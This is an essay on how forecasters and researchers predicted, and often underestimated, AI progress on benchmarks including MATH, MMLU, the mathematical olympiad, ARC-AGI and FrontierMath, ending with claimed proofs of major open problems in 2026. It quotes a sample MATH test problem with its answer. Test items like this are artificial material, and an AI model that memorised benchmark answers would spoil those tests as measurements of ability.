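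Analogical reasoning means seeing that two situations share a pattern. In a typical problem, *abc* changes to *abd*, and the solver must say how *ijk* should change. In 2023 researchers at the University of California, Los Angeles, reported that GPT-3 did as well as college students or better on most of the analogy problems they tried. Mitchell and Martha Lewis then changed the problems, for example by reordering the alphabet. People still did well, but the GPT models did much worse. The newest model they tested was GPT-4, which is now several generations old. Newer models can still match parts incorrectly, as Gemini 3 Pro did with the "Super Bowl" pun. Even so, matching students on the standard problems is well over 8.5% of the way.

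Robotic grasping remains the furthest from human ability of the four, as Dollar's answer implied, but robots can now fold unfamiliar laundry for hours, so the pace he estimated looks much too slow. He had also noticed that progress was accelerating. A very low answer did not reliably indicate a slow subfield, however. Hall's estimate for computer-assisted training was just as low, yet students now get explanations of almost any school subject from language models.

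## Competition mathematics, 2021–2025

Competition mathematics is easier to score than most of the subfields Hanson asked about, since each problem has one correct answer. In early 2021 researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, released MATH, a benchmark of such problems, on which the best language model scored 6.9%. Professional forecasters expected 12.7% by the end of June 2022, but the actual figure was 50.3%.

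*Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021) describes 12,500 problems from American high-school competitions, 7,500 for training models and 5,000 for testing them. In one of the easier problems, the solver must find how many different pairs of marbles Tom can choose from one red, one green, one blue and three identical yellow marbles. The answer is seven, made up of six pairs of different colours and one pair of yellows. A program compares the model's final answer with the correct one and ignores the working.

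The models scored between 3.0% and 6.9%. Even on the easiest of five difficulty levels, the best model got only about 15%. Hendrycks and colleagues also gave 20 problems each to six university students, who had an hour and no calculator. A student who disliked mathematics got 40%, and a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad got 90%, making only arithmetic slips. With 20 questions, the standard error on the 40% is about 11 percentage points, so that score is only a rough guide to what an educated adult can do.

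### A projection of 10³⁵ parameters

Larger models did slightly better than smaller ones. Hendrycks and colleagues extended this trend, assuming that the score rises by the same number of points each time the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers in a neural network, grows tenfold. They calculated that a model would need about 10³⁵ parameters to score 40%. GPT-3, the largest model they tested, had 175 billion, or about 10¹¹.

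A reconstruction from their published scores gives the same figure. GPT-2 scored 5.4% with 0.1 billion parameters and 6.9% with 1.5 billion. A fifteenfold increase is about 1.18 tenfold increases, because log₁₀ 15 ≈ 1.18, so each tenfold increase added

1.5 ÷ 1.18 ≈ 1.3 points

Getting from 6.9% to 40% takes another 33 points, or about 26 tenfold increases. Multiplying 1.5 billion by 10²⁶ gives roughly 10³⁵.

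The exact number means little, because it varies greatly with the models and the type of line one chooses. The table applies the same reasoning to two pairs of models from the paper, first assuming a fixed gain in percentage points and then a fixed gain in log-odds.

| Models compared | Parameters for 40%, fixed gain in points | Parameters for 40%, fixed gain in log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 0.1 and 1.5 billion parameters, with extra training on mathematics | 10³⁵ | 10¹⁹ |
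| GPT-3, 13 and 175 billion parameters, with no extra training | 10²⁹ | 10¹⁶ |

Even the lowest figure is tens of thousands of times the size of GPT-3, so all four calculations support the paper's more modest conclusion that simply building bigger versions of the same models would not work any time soon. To their credit, Hendrycks and colleagues wrote that large gains at a practical cost would need "new algorithmic advancements", and they gave no date.

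Their results also suggested that better training material could make up for a large difference in model size. They had built a separate collection of exercises and solutions for training, and a GPT-2 model with 0.1 billion parameters trained on it did about as well as a GPT-3 model 130 times larger that was not.

### Steinhardt's forecasting contest

In August 2021, Jacob Steinhardt, one of the researchers behind MATH, commissioned forecasts of the best published score on each of four benchmarks on 30 June of 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025. Between 60 and 70 people took part through Hypermind, a platform that pays for accurate predictions.

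One of the other three was MMLU, the set of exam questions mentioned earlier, which covers 57 subjects. The remaining two tested vision. One asks programs what is happening in short videos, and the other measures robustness, meaning how well programs identify small photographs that have been altered slightly to cause mistakes.

| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
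| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Video recognition | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| Image robustness | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The results for MATH and MMLU fell outside the forecasters' 90% ranges. According to Planned Obsolescence, a blog about AI, the forecasters had thought a MATH score above 20% extremely unlikely. However, they slightly overestimated progress on robustness.

Steinhardt had expected even slower progress on MATH than the forecasters did, and was surprised that their prediction for 2025 was as high as 52%. At least one person had told his group that the benchmark was pointless because it was so far beyond what models could do.

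The forecasters may not have tried very hard, since the prizes averaged only about $80 a person for each benchmark. Hypermind's website also limited how wide a range they could enter on some questions. But Steinhardt had separately paid about $2,500 for a forecast from Samotsvety, a group with a strong record, which could enter any range. The score reached in June 2022 was at about the 75th percentile of Samotsvety's forecast for 2026.

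Google announced Minerva, the model that scored 50.3%, on 30 June 2022, the day the forecasts fell due. Dyer and Gur-Ari (2022) introduced it in *Minerva* by remarking that language models still fell far short of people at quantitative reasoning. The best score published before then was still the original 6.9%, so if Google had waited a day, the forecast of 12.7% would have looked too high.

The contest's forecasters had expected scores of 21%, 31% and 52% for the following years. Each forecast is between 0.5 and 0.9 higher in log-odds than the one before. The actual score rose by 2.6 log-odds units in the period to June 2022 and by 0.8 over the next year. The forecasters were about right on the ordinary pace of improvement but missed the very large jump before June 2022.

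They had some reason to allow for such a jump. Scores on LAMBADA, an earlier language test, had risen from 7.3% to 49% within a year of its release. When a benchmark is new, few people have tried to do well on it, so the first score may reflect lack of effort as much as difficulty.

### How Minerva reached 50.3%

In *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models*, Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues (2022) started with PaLM, a general-purpose language model Google had already trained, and made three changes that together produced the jump.

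Google's team first trained the model further on mathematical text. Programs that collect web pages for training usually strip out the code that displays formulas, which can leave explanations without their equations. The team searched for pages that contained formulas and kept the formulas intact. They added scientific papers, for a total of 38.5 billion tokens (words or pieces of words).

Minerva also wrote out its working before giving an answer. Its prompt contained four problems with worked solutions, which it imitated.

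Finally, they had the largest version write 64 solutions to each problem and took the most common final answer. This works because correct solutions share the same final answer, while wrong ones usually scatter across many. Suppose a model finds the right answer in 34% of its attempts and no single wrong answer appears in more than 10%. Any one attempt will probably fail, but over 64 attempts the right answer will almost always get the most votes. Voting does worse than a single attempt when one wrong answer is much more common than the right one. If 40% of attempts give the same wrong answer and only 25% are correct, the wrong answer will usually get the most votes.

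| Size of model | PaLM | Minerva, one attempt | Minerva, majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | 1.5% | 14.1% | 25.4% |
| 62 billion | 4.4% | 27.6% | 43.4% |
| 540 billion | 8.8% | 33.6% | 50.3% |

The smallest Minerva beat the largest PaLM on a single attempt, although it was more than 60 times smaller. At the largest size, training on mathematical text raised the score by about 25 points, and voting raised it by another 17.

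Size also helped Minerva more than GPT-2, with each tenfold increase in parameters adding about 11 points to its single-attempt score, compared with 1.3 for GPT-2. Repeating the calculation behind the 10³⁵ figure with Minerva's scores gives about 2 trillion parameters for 40% accuracy, without voting. The original projection assumed that the benefit of size would stay the same, but that benefit depended on how people trained and used the models.

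Minerva was still a transformer trained to predict text, and taking a vote among its answers was hardly a conceptual breakthrough. Hendrycks and colleagues were right that the 2021 models could not succeed through size alone, but what was missing was easier to supply than their call for an algorithmic advance suggested.

They had even tried one of the ingredients, written-out steps. When GPT-2 wrote a full solution before answering, its score fell from 6.9% to 5.3%. They suspected that an early mistake threw off everything after it, and predicted that writing out steps might help once models made fewer mistakes. That was a good forecast. Someone who took the experiment as evidence about the technique in general, and not just about GPT-2, would have dismissed a method that all the later record scores relied on.

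### Why accuracy is hard to project

The snowball effect also helps to explain why scores can jump. Suppose a problem takes ten steps and the model must get every one right. If it gets each step right 80% of the time, it solves the problem about 11% of the time (0.8¹⁰). Halving the rate of mistakes, to 90% accuracy per step, raises the score to 35%, and halving it again, to 95%, raises the score to 60%. In 2021, a forecaster who could see only final answers could not have known how close the models were to the per-step accuracy at which scores rise quickly.

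Multiple-choice tests have a different problem, which Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) examined on twelve benchmarks, including MMLU, in *Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale*. Researchers can predict quite well how the probability a language model gives to the correct answer will rise with the computing power used in training. But the model's score also depends on the probabilities it gives to the wrong options, because it gets a question right only if the correct answer has the highest probability.

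An invented question with two options illustrates the problem. Each option's column gives its probability among all possible words, and the share is the correct option's probability divided by the sum of both options' probabilities.

| Model | Correct option | Wrong option | Share for the correct option | Marked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 1% | 2% | 33% | Wrong |
| Medium | 3% | 5% | 38% | Wrong |
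| Large | 9% | 6% | 60% | Right |

The probability of the correct option triples each time, but the mark stays at zero and then becomes one. To predict when the mark will change, a forecaster also needs to predict the probability of the wrong option, which changes much less regularly. Larger models learn which answers are plausible, so a tempting wrong answer can also become more probable.

Schaeffer and colleagues measured how much predictability each stage loses. For each question in a set of school science questions, they calculated the correlation between the result and the computing power used in training. About 90% of questions had a correlation above 0.75 when the result was the logarithm of the correct answer's probability. Only about 40% did when the result was that probability as a share of the total for the available options, and the correlation was weaker still for right-or-wrong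 marks.

The models in this study were small by 2024 standards, with at most 13 billion parameters, and MATH is not multiple-choice. But right-or-wrong marking hides gradual progress on both multiple-choice and free-response tests, because a solution with nine correct steps out of ten scores the same as one with none.

Tracking probabilities instead of scores would make it easier to forecast what a larger version of the same model will do, but it would not have helped anyone predict in 2021 that Google would soon train a model on 38.5 billion tokens of mathematics.

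### The second year

In July 2022, Steinhardt published his own forecasts for June 2023, with his reasoning. Extending a straight line through the first two record scores on MATH gave 85%. He expected progress to slow after such a large jump, and guessed that it would continue at 60% of the earlier pace, which gave 71%. He also listed possible improvements and estimated how much each might add. For example, a smaller version of Minerva produced at least one correct solution in 256 attempts on at least 68% of problems. Voting picked out a correct solution far less often, so a better way of choosing among attempts could raise the score considerably.

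Steinhardt's final median forecasts were 73% for MATH and 82% for MMLU. *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) reports results of 69.6% and 86.4%, both well within his range. He judged that the Metaculus crowd forecast did slightly better than his. Hypermind's forecasters did reasonably well on MATH, with a median of 64%, but their median for MMLU was only 72.5%, and the result was again far outside their range.

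OpenAI set both records with GPT-4 or a version of it. For the MATH record, its researchers had the model write solutions to the training problems, kept those that reached the right answer, and trained the model on them. They did this only to make its solutions easier to read line by line, but Steinhardt thought it had probably improved accuracy as well. He attributed the gain over Minerva roughly as follows:

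- 8 points to training on its own successful solutions;
- 5 points to GPT-4's greater size;
- 4 points to a better balance between the model's size and the amount of training data;
- 2 points to more general training data;
- minus 1 point for less additional training on mathematics.

These are guesses, since OpenAI had published few details about GPT-4. He had anticipated most of the sources, but had forgotten that new models also train on more data and could be worse than the old ones in some respects.

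The contest's rules also kept some results out of the record. OpenAI had trained a program to pick the best of many solutions. The program would have added about 10 points, but its training used material that the rules excluded. In August 2023 a version of GPT-4 that could write and run code reached 84.3%. That did not count either, because the students had worked by hand, and a computer can solve many competition problems by trying a thousand possibilities.

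In 2022 Steinhardt thought that machine learning researchers would do worse than professional forecasters, but in 2023 he found the reverse. He suggested that his earlier impression came from casual conversations, and that researchers who made formal numerical forecasts took more care. Sarma and colleagues use his results to argue for frequent tournaments on questions that resolve within six months to two years. But the better forecasts came after Minerva's results had shown that large jumps were possible, and two benchmarks in one year are a weak test.

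OpenAI took training on successful solutions much further with its reasoning models. In September 2024 it reported that o1 had scored 94.8% on a sample of 500 MATH problems, above the olympiad medallist's 90%. The contest's forecasters had expected 52% by June 2025.

### Forecasts of an olympiad gold medal

The International Mathematical Olympiad is much harder than MATH. Contestants get six problems over two days and must write a proof for each, which judges score out of seven points. The problems are new every year, so a model cannot have seen the answers in training.

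Between June and October 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on risks to humanity with 169 participants. Some were specialists in fields such as AI, and others were "superforecasters", people with strong records on other questions. Several of the tournament's questions were about AI progress. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the probabilities participants had given to what happened. QuALITY, in the third row, tests whether a model can answer questions about long passages of text.

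| Outcome | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Better language models raised all four results, which should therefore count as closer to one surprise than four. The specialists did better than the superforecasters on every question, but even they put the chance of the medal below 10%.

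The superforecasters were slow to take Minerva into account. In their first round of forecasts, they gave only a 5% chance that the best MATH score would exceed 55% in 2024, even though Minerva had already reached 50.3% or was about to. They raised their forecasts after discussion with the other participants.

Both groups also underestimated how much companies would spend. They expected the most expensive training run of 2030 to cost between about $100 million and $180 million, according to Planned Obsolescence. Stanford University's AI Index later estimated that Google's Gemini Ultra, announced in December 2023, cost about $191 million to train. A forecaster who thinks budgets will stay small will expect slower progress, even if they understand the methods well.

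Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two prominent writers on AI safety, also made forecasts about the olympiad, after an exchange in late 2021. Christiano expected AI to improve fairly smoothly, in line with measurable trends, while Yudkowsky thought sudden jumps more likely. They chose the olympiad because it was one of the few topics on which their views implied different near-term predictions. Yudkowsky gave a higher probability than Christiano to a program being able to win gold by 2025. A gold medal by then would be evidence for Yudkowsky's view, but one event can't settle whether AI generally improves smoothly or in jumps.

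In July 2024 Google DeepMind's programs solved four of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, scoring one point below the gold-medal threshold. People first had to translate the problems into a formal mathematical language, and one solution took up to three days. On Manifold, a prediction market, one commenter cited Apple research as evidence that language models match patterns instead of reasoning. Another replied that the eventual winner probably wouldn't be "just an LLM" (a large language model), though it might include one.

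The next olympiad took place on 15 and 16 July 2025. Shortly beforehand, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, noted in *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities* that no system had yet reached a gold-medal score. On 12 July, the Manifold prediction market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* put the chance of gold by the end of the year at 45%.

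Within days of the contest, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced a score of 35 out of 42, the minimum for a gold medal. Both companies used reasoning models that read the problems and wrote proofs in ordinary language within the contestants' time limit of two 4.5-hour sessions. The olympiad's coordinators graded Google's solutions. OpenAI had three former medallists grade its solutions independently, so its result did not have the same official standing. Neither model solved the sixth problem, the hardest of the set.

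Some forecasting questions about the olympiad have stricter conditions. Metaculus' *When will an open-source AI win a Gold Medal* (2021), for example, requires a program that anyone can download, and neither company had released its model for download.

Forecasters who had seen several years of such results did better on at least one harder test. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, the median forecast in a survey about 2025 progress was 40% for FrontierMath, a set of extremely difficult problems, and the best score was 40.7%.

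## Tests built to defeat current systems: ARC-AGI and FrontierMath

FrontierMath and a series of puzzle tests called ARC-AGI consist of problems chosen because the best AI systems of the day got them wrong. A score near zero reflects that choice as well as how far AI still has to go, so a forecaster who starts from it will tend to overestimate how long AI will take to solve the problems.

Suppose a model can answer 700 of 1,000 candidate questions, and the test's makers discard those 700 and publish the other 300. The same model scores 70% on the full set and 0% on the published test. A year later, a better model can answer 850 of the original 1,000, including all of the 700. The best score has risen by 15 points on the full set, but by 50 points on the published test.

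Some of the old model's failures will also have been bad luck. If the model gets a question right half the time and the test makers try it only once, the question has an even chance of entering the test as one the model "cannot" do.

Selecting questions can also make scores climb faster. In Ho and colleagues' formula, the score rises more steeply when the questions are close together in difficulty. If the makers remove the questions that current models can answer and those that ordinary people can't, the rest may be so similar in difficulty that a modest improvement can enable a model to answer most of them.

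### Learning a rule from a few examples

An ARC-AGI puzzle consists of a few pairs of coloured grids and an unstated rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. In one puzzle, the first grid has green lines on a black background, and in the second, yellow fills every area the lines enclose. The solver then gets a new grid and has to draw the result.

François Chollet, then a software engineer at Google, published the first version in 2019 with his paper *On the Measure of Intelligence*. He argued that skill at a particular task is poor evidence of intelligence, because developers can produce it with enough training data or built-in knowledge. Deep Blue, for example, played superb chess but could not have learned checkers. Chollet wanted to measure how efficiently a system learns new skills, given what it already knows and how much practice it has had. Each puzzle therefore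 has its own rule, comes with only a few examples and requires little knowledge beyond what young children have, such as how to count and that a cluster of squares can be one object.

Chollet did not expect bigger language models to pass. In June 2024, when he helped launch a prize of more than $1 million for solving the puzzles, he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that feeding a language model more data makes it more skilful but not more intelligent. He thought such models mostly retrieved and combined patterns from their training, and could not work out a rule that was new to them. The scores supported his view. GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o, a far more capable model, scored 5% in 2024, a rate of improvement that would reach 75% in 2080 if it continued in a straight line.

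OpenAI's reasoning model o3 reached 75.7% on ARC-AGI in December 2024. ARC Prize, the organisation that runs the tests, estimated the cost at about $26 a puzzle. With 172 times as much computing, o3 scored 87.5%, at roughly $4,500 a puzzle. Two people who had tried the hidden puzzles scored 97% and 98%, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026).

Chollet called the result a surprising and important jump. He did not think o3 was artificial general intelligence (AGI), because it still failed some very easy puzzles, and he correctly predicted that it would score under 30% on the next version. He said he would recognise AGI when nobody could invent tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. Under that criterion, he could release a harder test after each success without changing his standard.

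Chollet's narrow claim about scaling held up. GPT-4.5, a much larger conventional language model that OpenAI released two months later, scored about 10%. But OpenAI had built o3 from a language model, and it announced o3's result only six months after Chollet's interview. Like Bar-Hillel, Chollet saw that the field needed a change of approach but didn't foresee how soon it would come.

### Version 2

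Version 2 appeared in March 2025 with more complicated rules, and the reasoning models of the time scored in the low single digits. Between two and ten members of the public tried each puzzle, and ARC Prize kept only the puzzles that at least two of them had solved. This selection also guaranteed that people as a group would score 100%, but the average person could score much lower. If ten people tried each puzzle and only two solved it, the average score would be 20%.

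The costs in this table are per puzzle.

| Date | System | Version | Score | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | o3, preview | 1 | 75.7% | $26 |
| February 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 | 98% | $0.52 |
| 2025 contest | Best entry | 2 | 24% | $0.20 |
| December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 2 | 37.6% | $2.20 |
| December 2025 | Poetiq, extra software around an existing model | 2 | 54% | $30 |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 | 2 | 92.5% | no figure |
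| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 | 2 | 95.8% | no figure |

The 2025 figures come from Knoop (2025), *ARC Prize 2025 Results & Analysis*, and the GPT-5.6 and GPT-6.2 figures come from ARC Prize's leaderboard. Zvi Mowshowitz gives the cost for Gemini in *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*. The cost of a good score on version 1 fell about fiftyfold in the fourteen months between o3 and Gemini.

Not all of this was a gain in general learning ability. Knoop noticed that one of Google's models used ARC's number code for colours in its reasoning without being told it. The model had probably seen a lot of ARC material in training. The hidden puzzles were still new to it, but it was already familiar with the format, and Chollet had wanted to test people and machines on unfamiliar problems.

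### Version 3

Chollet and his colleagues responded to the rising scores with a different kind of test. Version 3, released in March 2026, consists of small turn-based games without instructions. A player has to discover what the controls do, what the goal is and how to win. The score depends on how many actions a system takes compared with the median person who completed the same level.

Every leading model scored below 1%. According to The Decoder, the test's creators took this to show how far AI remained from human-like adaptability. But they had designed the games around things that current models did badly, so the low scores were weak evidence of how far AI had to go. By May, developers who gave existing models extra tools were reporting scores of 38% to 63% on the public games, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*. These scores were self-reported, and developers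 could practise on the public games, but the results still suggest that the models were closer to human-like adaptability than the original scores implied.

ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports a score of 0.43% for GPT-5.5. GPT-5.6 scored 7.78% about three months later. A straight line through the two scores reaches 90% in spring 2029, while a line through their log-odds reaches it around the end of November 2026. In July, The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* remarked, with some irony, that extending the line "the way the AI guys like to do" would put saturation of the test by the end of the year.

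Even that was slightly too slow. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16% on 24 July, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026). In September ARC Prize published two scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, 62.7% and 99.9%.

### One model, two scores

*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, by ARC Prize, explains the difference. ARC Prize tested the same model with two harnesses. A harness is the software that shows a model the game and passes back its moves.

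With the Standard harness, a model has to select what to write in its notes, and it carries only those notes through the game. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long histories, using memory features that OpenAI designed for its own models.

| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Provider Adapter |
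|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

The costs here are rounded and cover the whole test. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 for each game they attempted, before bonuses.

The 62.7% is the better figure for comparing companies because every model gets the same simple interface. It also shows that Astra still had trouble choosing what to write down. The 99.9% shows that Astra could work out nearly all of the games when its earlier reasoning was kept. Memory made more difference than reasoning effort, since Astra scored higher with the Provider Adapter and no reasoning than with the Standard harness and maximum reasoning.

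The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* criticises a widely shared comparison between Astra's 99.9% and GPT-5.6's 7.8%, because the two scores came from different harnesses. On the Standard harness alone, scores rose from 7.8% to 62.7% in eight weeks, which is still very fast. GPT-5.6's low score was also partly due to a memory problem. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, the version tested, went from 13.3% to 38.3% on the public games once it could keep its reasoning.

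Chollet accepted such settings as long as they are available to every customer and were not developed for ARC-AGI-3. He ruled out harnesses that contain knowledge of the test, as The Decoder reported.

ARC Prize also admitted that its staff had wrongly expected AI systems to keep needing more actions than people even after they could win the games. With the Provider Adapter and maximum effort, Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. ARC Prize called this a major milestone but did not claim that Astra was AGI, pointing out that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the real world. It is now considering tests of open-ended innovation and of whether AI systems can improve themselves. On 20 November its leaderboard listed OpenAI's GPT-6.2 at 100% on version 3.

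Systems took about six years to pass 90% on version 1 of ARC-AGI, about sixteen months on version 2 and less than six months on version 3. Extending this series to version 4 would be a mistake, because developers did not put the same effort into each version. Few worked hard on version 1 until the prize made it famous, whereas OpenAI was adjusting its settings for version 3 within four months of the test's release.

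### FrontierMath

In November 2024, Epoch AI released FrontierMath, a set of hundreds of new problems written by more than 60 mathematicians. Each problem has a definite answer that a program can check and nobody is likely to guess. A specialist may need hours or days to solve one. The best models at the time solved fewer than 2% of the problems.

Epoch showed some of the problems to the Fields Medalists Terence Tao and Timothy Gowers. Tao expected the problems to "resist AIs for several years at least". Gowers thought that getting even one right was well beyond the systems of the day.

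About six weeks later OpenAI announced that o3 had scored about 25% on FrontierMath. When Epoch tested the public version of o3 in 2025, it scored about 10%. Both scores were much higher than one would have expected from the scores at launch. In July 2025 Epoch added Tier 4, a harder set of research-level problems.

| Date | Best system | Tier 4 problems | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Best model at launch | 50 | about 5% |
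| Autumn 2025 | GPT-5 Pro | 48 | 13% |
| Early 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 48 | 38% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 43, corrected | 97.6% |

Astra soon solved the last Tier 4 problem that no AI had solved, and Epoch declared the tier saturated, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). Tier 4 had lasted about fourteen months, and Tao had made his estimate less than two years earlier.

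The last row of the table is not strictly comparable with the others. In June 2026 Epoch published a corrected version after finding errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. Not every error changes an answer, and the 42% covers all four tiers, so it isn't enough to calculate how much the errors had lowered the highest possible score on Tier 4. But some of the rise from 38% to 97.6% may have come from corrections to the test rather than better models.

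OpenAI had paid for FrontierMath, which raised the suspicion that its models had an unfair advantage. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* states that OpenAI had access to 28 of the 48 problems and their solutions, while Epoch withheld the other 20. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 solved 25% of the problems OpenAI could see and 55% of those it could not. If leaked solutions had raised the score, one would expect the opposite result, but with so few problems the difference could be due to chance.

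Traders on a prediction market also expected slower progress than occurred. In May 2026, traders on Manifold's *What will be the best FrontierMath Tier 4 score* gave a 4% chance to a score of 90% or more by the end of the year and thought 60–70% was the most likely range. They already knew that GPT-5.4 had scored 38%, but they did not foresee that a model would solve almost all the remaining problems within four months.

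### Problems that no one had solved

When models can solve the hardest problems with known answers, testers can turn to unsolved ones. Epoch AI started its *FrontierMath* project on open problems for this reason, and in September 2026 it added a set of problems that the mathematician Paul Erdős had posed or studied.

Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes how Thomas Bloom, who runs a website cataloguing Erdős problems, picked 68 that he considered important and difficult. Adamczewski and Bloom's *FrontierMath Erdős* says he chose them from a total of 652. Many Erdős problems are open only because hardly anyone has tried them, so the choice mattered. Bloom estimated that AI had previously solved only three to five problems of the calibre he wanted.

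A model has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a programming language for mathematical proofs. Lean's kernel, a small program, checks that every step follows from the ones before. Each model gets one attempt per problem, with a $300 budget and 72 hours of working time.

Astra solved 2 of the 68 problems, and four other models solved none. Epoch then made further attempts with Astra, using larger budgets and varying the setup, which raised the total to five. Astra solved one conjecture in all six attempts and another in all four, but solved two others in only one of three attempts each. Successful attempts cost between $47 and $1,384 each, but Epoch spent over $220,000 altogether, or over $44,000 for each problem solved.

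The score of 3% also understates Astra's mathematical ability, because writing a proof in Lean may take far more work than finding it. In May 2026, an OpenAI model resolved Erdős's unit distance conjecture in an 18-page proof. The Lean version was 1.2 million lines long, mostly because it had to derive a deep theorem that the paper could cite.

By 29 October, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many of the solutions were in one release of more than 700 proofs by OpenAI. OpenAI's solutions do not count as benchmark scores because it worked without Epoch's limits. But a quarter of the problems, which Bloom had chosen for their difficulty, had been solved within three months.

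### The claims of autumn 2026

Mathematicians had reason to be wary of such announcements. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then an OpenAI vice president, claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten unsolved Erdős problems. Bloom, whose website had listed the problems as open, replied that GPT-5 had found published solutions he did not know about.

In August 2026 OpenAI announced ten more results, this time with Lean proofs. As SiliconANGLE (2026) explains, Lean removes the need to trust the model, but a mathematician still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the original problem. OpenAI's Noam Brown had acknowledged that the company had tried other major problems without success, but as eWeek's *OpenAI's New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances* points out, OpenAI did not disclose how many.

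The larger claims came in the autumn. Three concern the Millennium Prize Problems, seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each. This was their status in late November 2026:

| Claim | Who and when | What supports it | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navier–Stokes: smooth fluid motion can break down | OpenAI, 8 September | A Lean proof | The paper describes a different argument |
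| Kakeya conjecture in every dimension | OpenAI, 26 October | Published AI output | Experts had begun to study it |
| Exponential Time Hypothesis is false | OpenAI, 26 October | Published AI output | Experts had begun to study it |
| Yang–Mills theory exists | OpenAI, 26 October | A Lean proof, and approval by five physicists | The written proof is unpublished, and half the prize problem is unsolved |
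| Riemann Hypothesis | Levent Alpöge of Anthropic with Claude, 20 November | A Lean proof that several independent programs have checked | Journal publication and general acceptance |

OpenAI used about 10,000 agents for 88 hours on Navier–Stokes, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI claims 10,000 of its AI agents solved one of mathematics' hardest* (2026). OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) came with a paper and a Lean proof, but a team under Anders Hansen of Cambridge found that the two do not match. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen still believes the Lean code contains a solution. OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced a stronger result on the same problem on 20 November.

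The evidence that the Riemann Hypothesis has been proved is unusually good for such a new result. The hypothesis concerns where a certain function equals zero, which determines how regularly the prime numbers are spread. Alpöge released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, without a conventional paper. A day later, the Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) declared "full confidence" in it. Dozens of people had compiled the code, and independently written programs had checked it. The formal statement of the hypothesis was already in Mathlib, Lean's shared library, where number theorists had vetted it. Two tools confirmed that Alpöge had proved exactly that statement.

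unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) noted that the Clay Institute still listed the Riemann hypothesis as unsolved on 22 November. The listing reflects the institute's rules rather than doubt about the proof, since they require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians.

Yang–Mills is less settled. Before a program could check a proof, somebody had to decide how to express "the theory exists" in Lean, and the five physicists who judged that formulation belonged to a committee that OpenAI had convened. They approved the formulation on 10 November but said they did not claim to fully understand the 1,147-page written proof. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* adds that the result does not address the other half of the problem, the "mass gap".

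### Do open problems make better tests?

Open problems avoid two faults of ordinary benchmarks. No model can have memorised a solution that nobody has found, although later models may learn it once someone publishes it. Lean can also check a proof without an answer key, and the answer key was a serious weakness of FrontierMath. The formal statement can still be wrong, but it is much shorter than the proof and people can read it.

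Tests made of open problems still have selection bias. A problem is open because everyone who tried it has failed, so the starting score is zero by definition. Companies also choose which successes to announce. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* calls such announcements an "existence proof", because they show that AI can solve some important problems but not how often it succeeds. Epoch measures how often by using a fixed list of problems and a fixed budget, at least for Erdős problems and models that have to write in Lean.

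Open problems are also a poor measure of how far current methods have to go. Tao said in March 2026 that people prize the Riemann Hypothesis partly because they are fairly sure it needs a new kind of mathematics or an unexpected connection. He later speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050. Superforecasters gave a 10% chance that another Millennium problem would be solved by the end of 2026. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* reports both forecasts and warns that the ability behind the proof may not extend far beyond mathematics and programming.

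Edward Witten, who helped write the official statement of the Yang–Mills problem, has similarly guessed, "at the risk of possibly sounding foolish", that a solution to the mass gap is pretty far off. The proof of existence built on techniques that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s, and Witten knows of nothing comparable for the mass gap.

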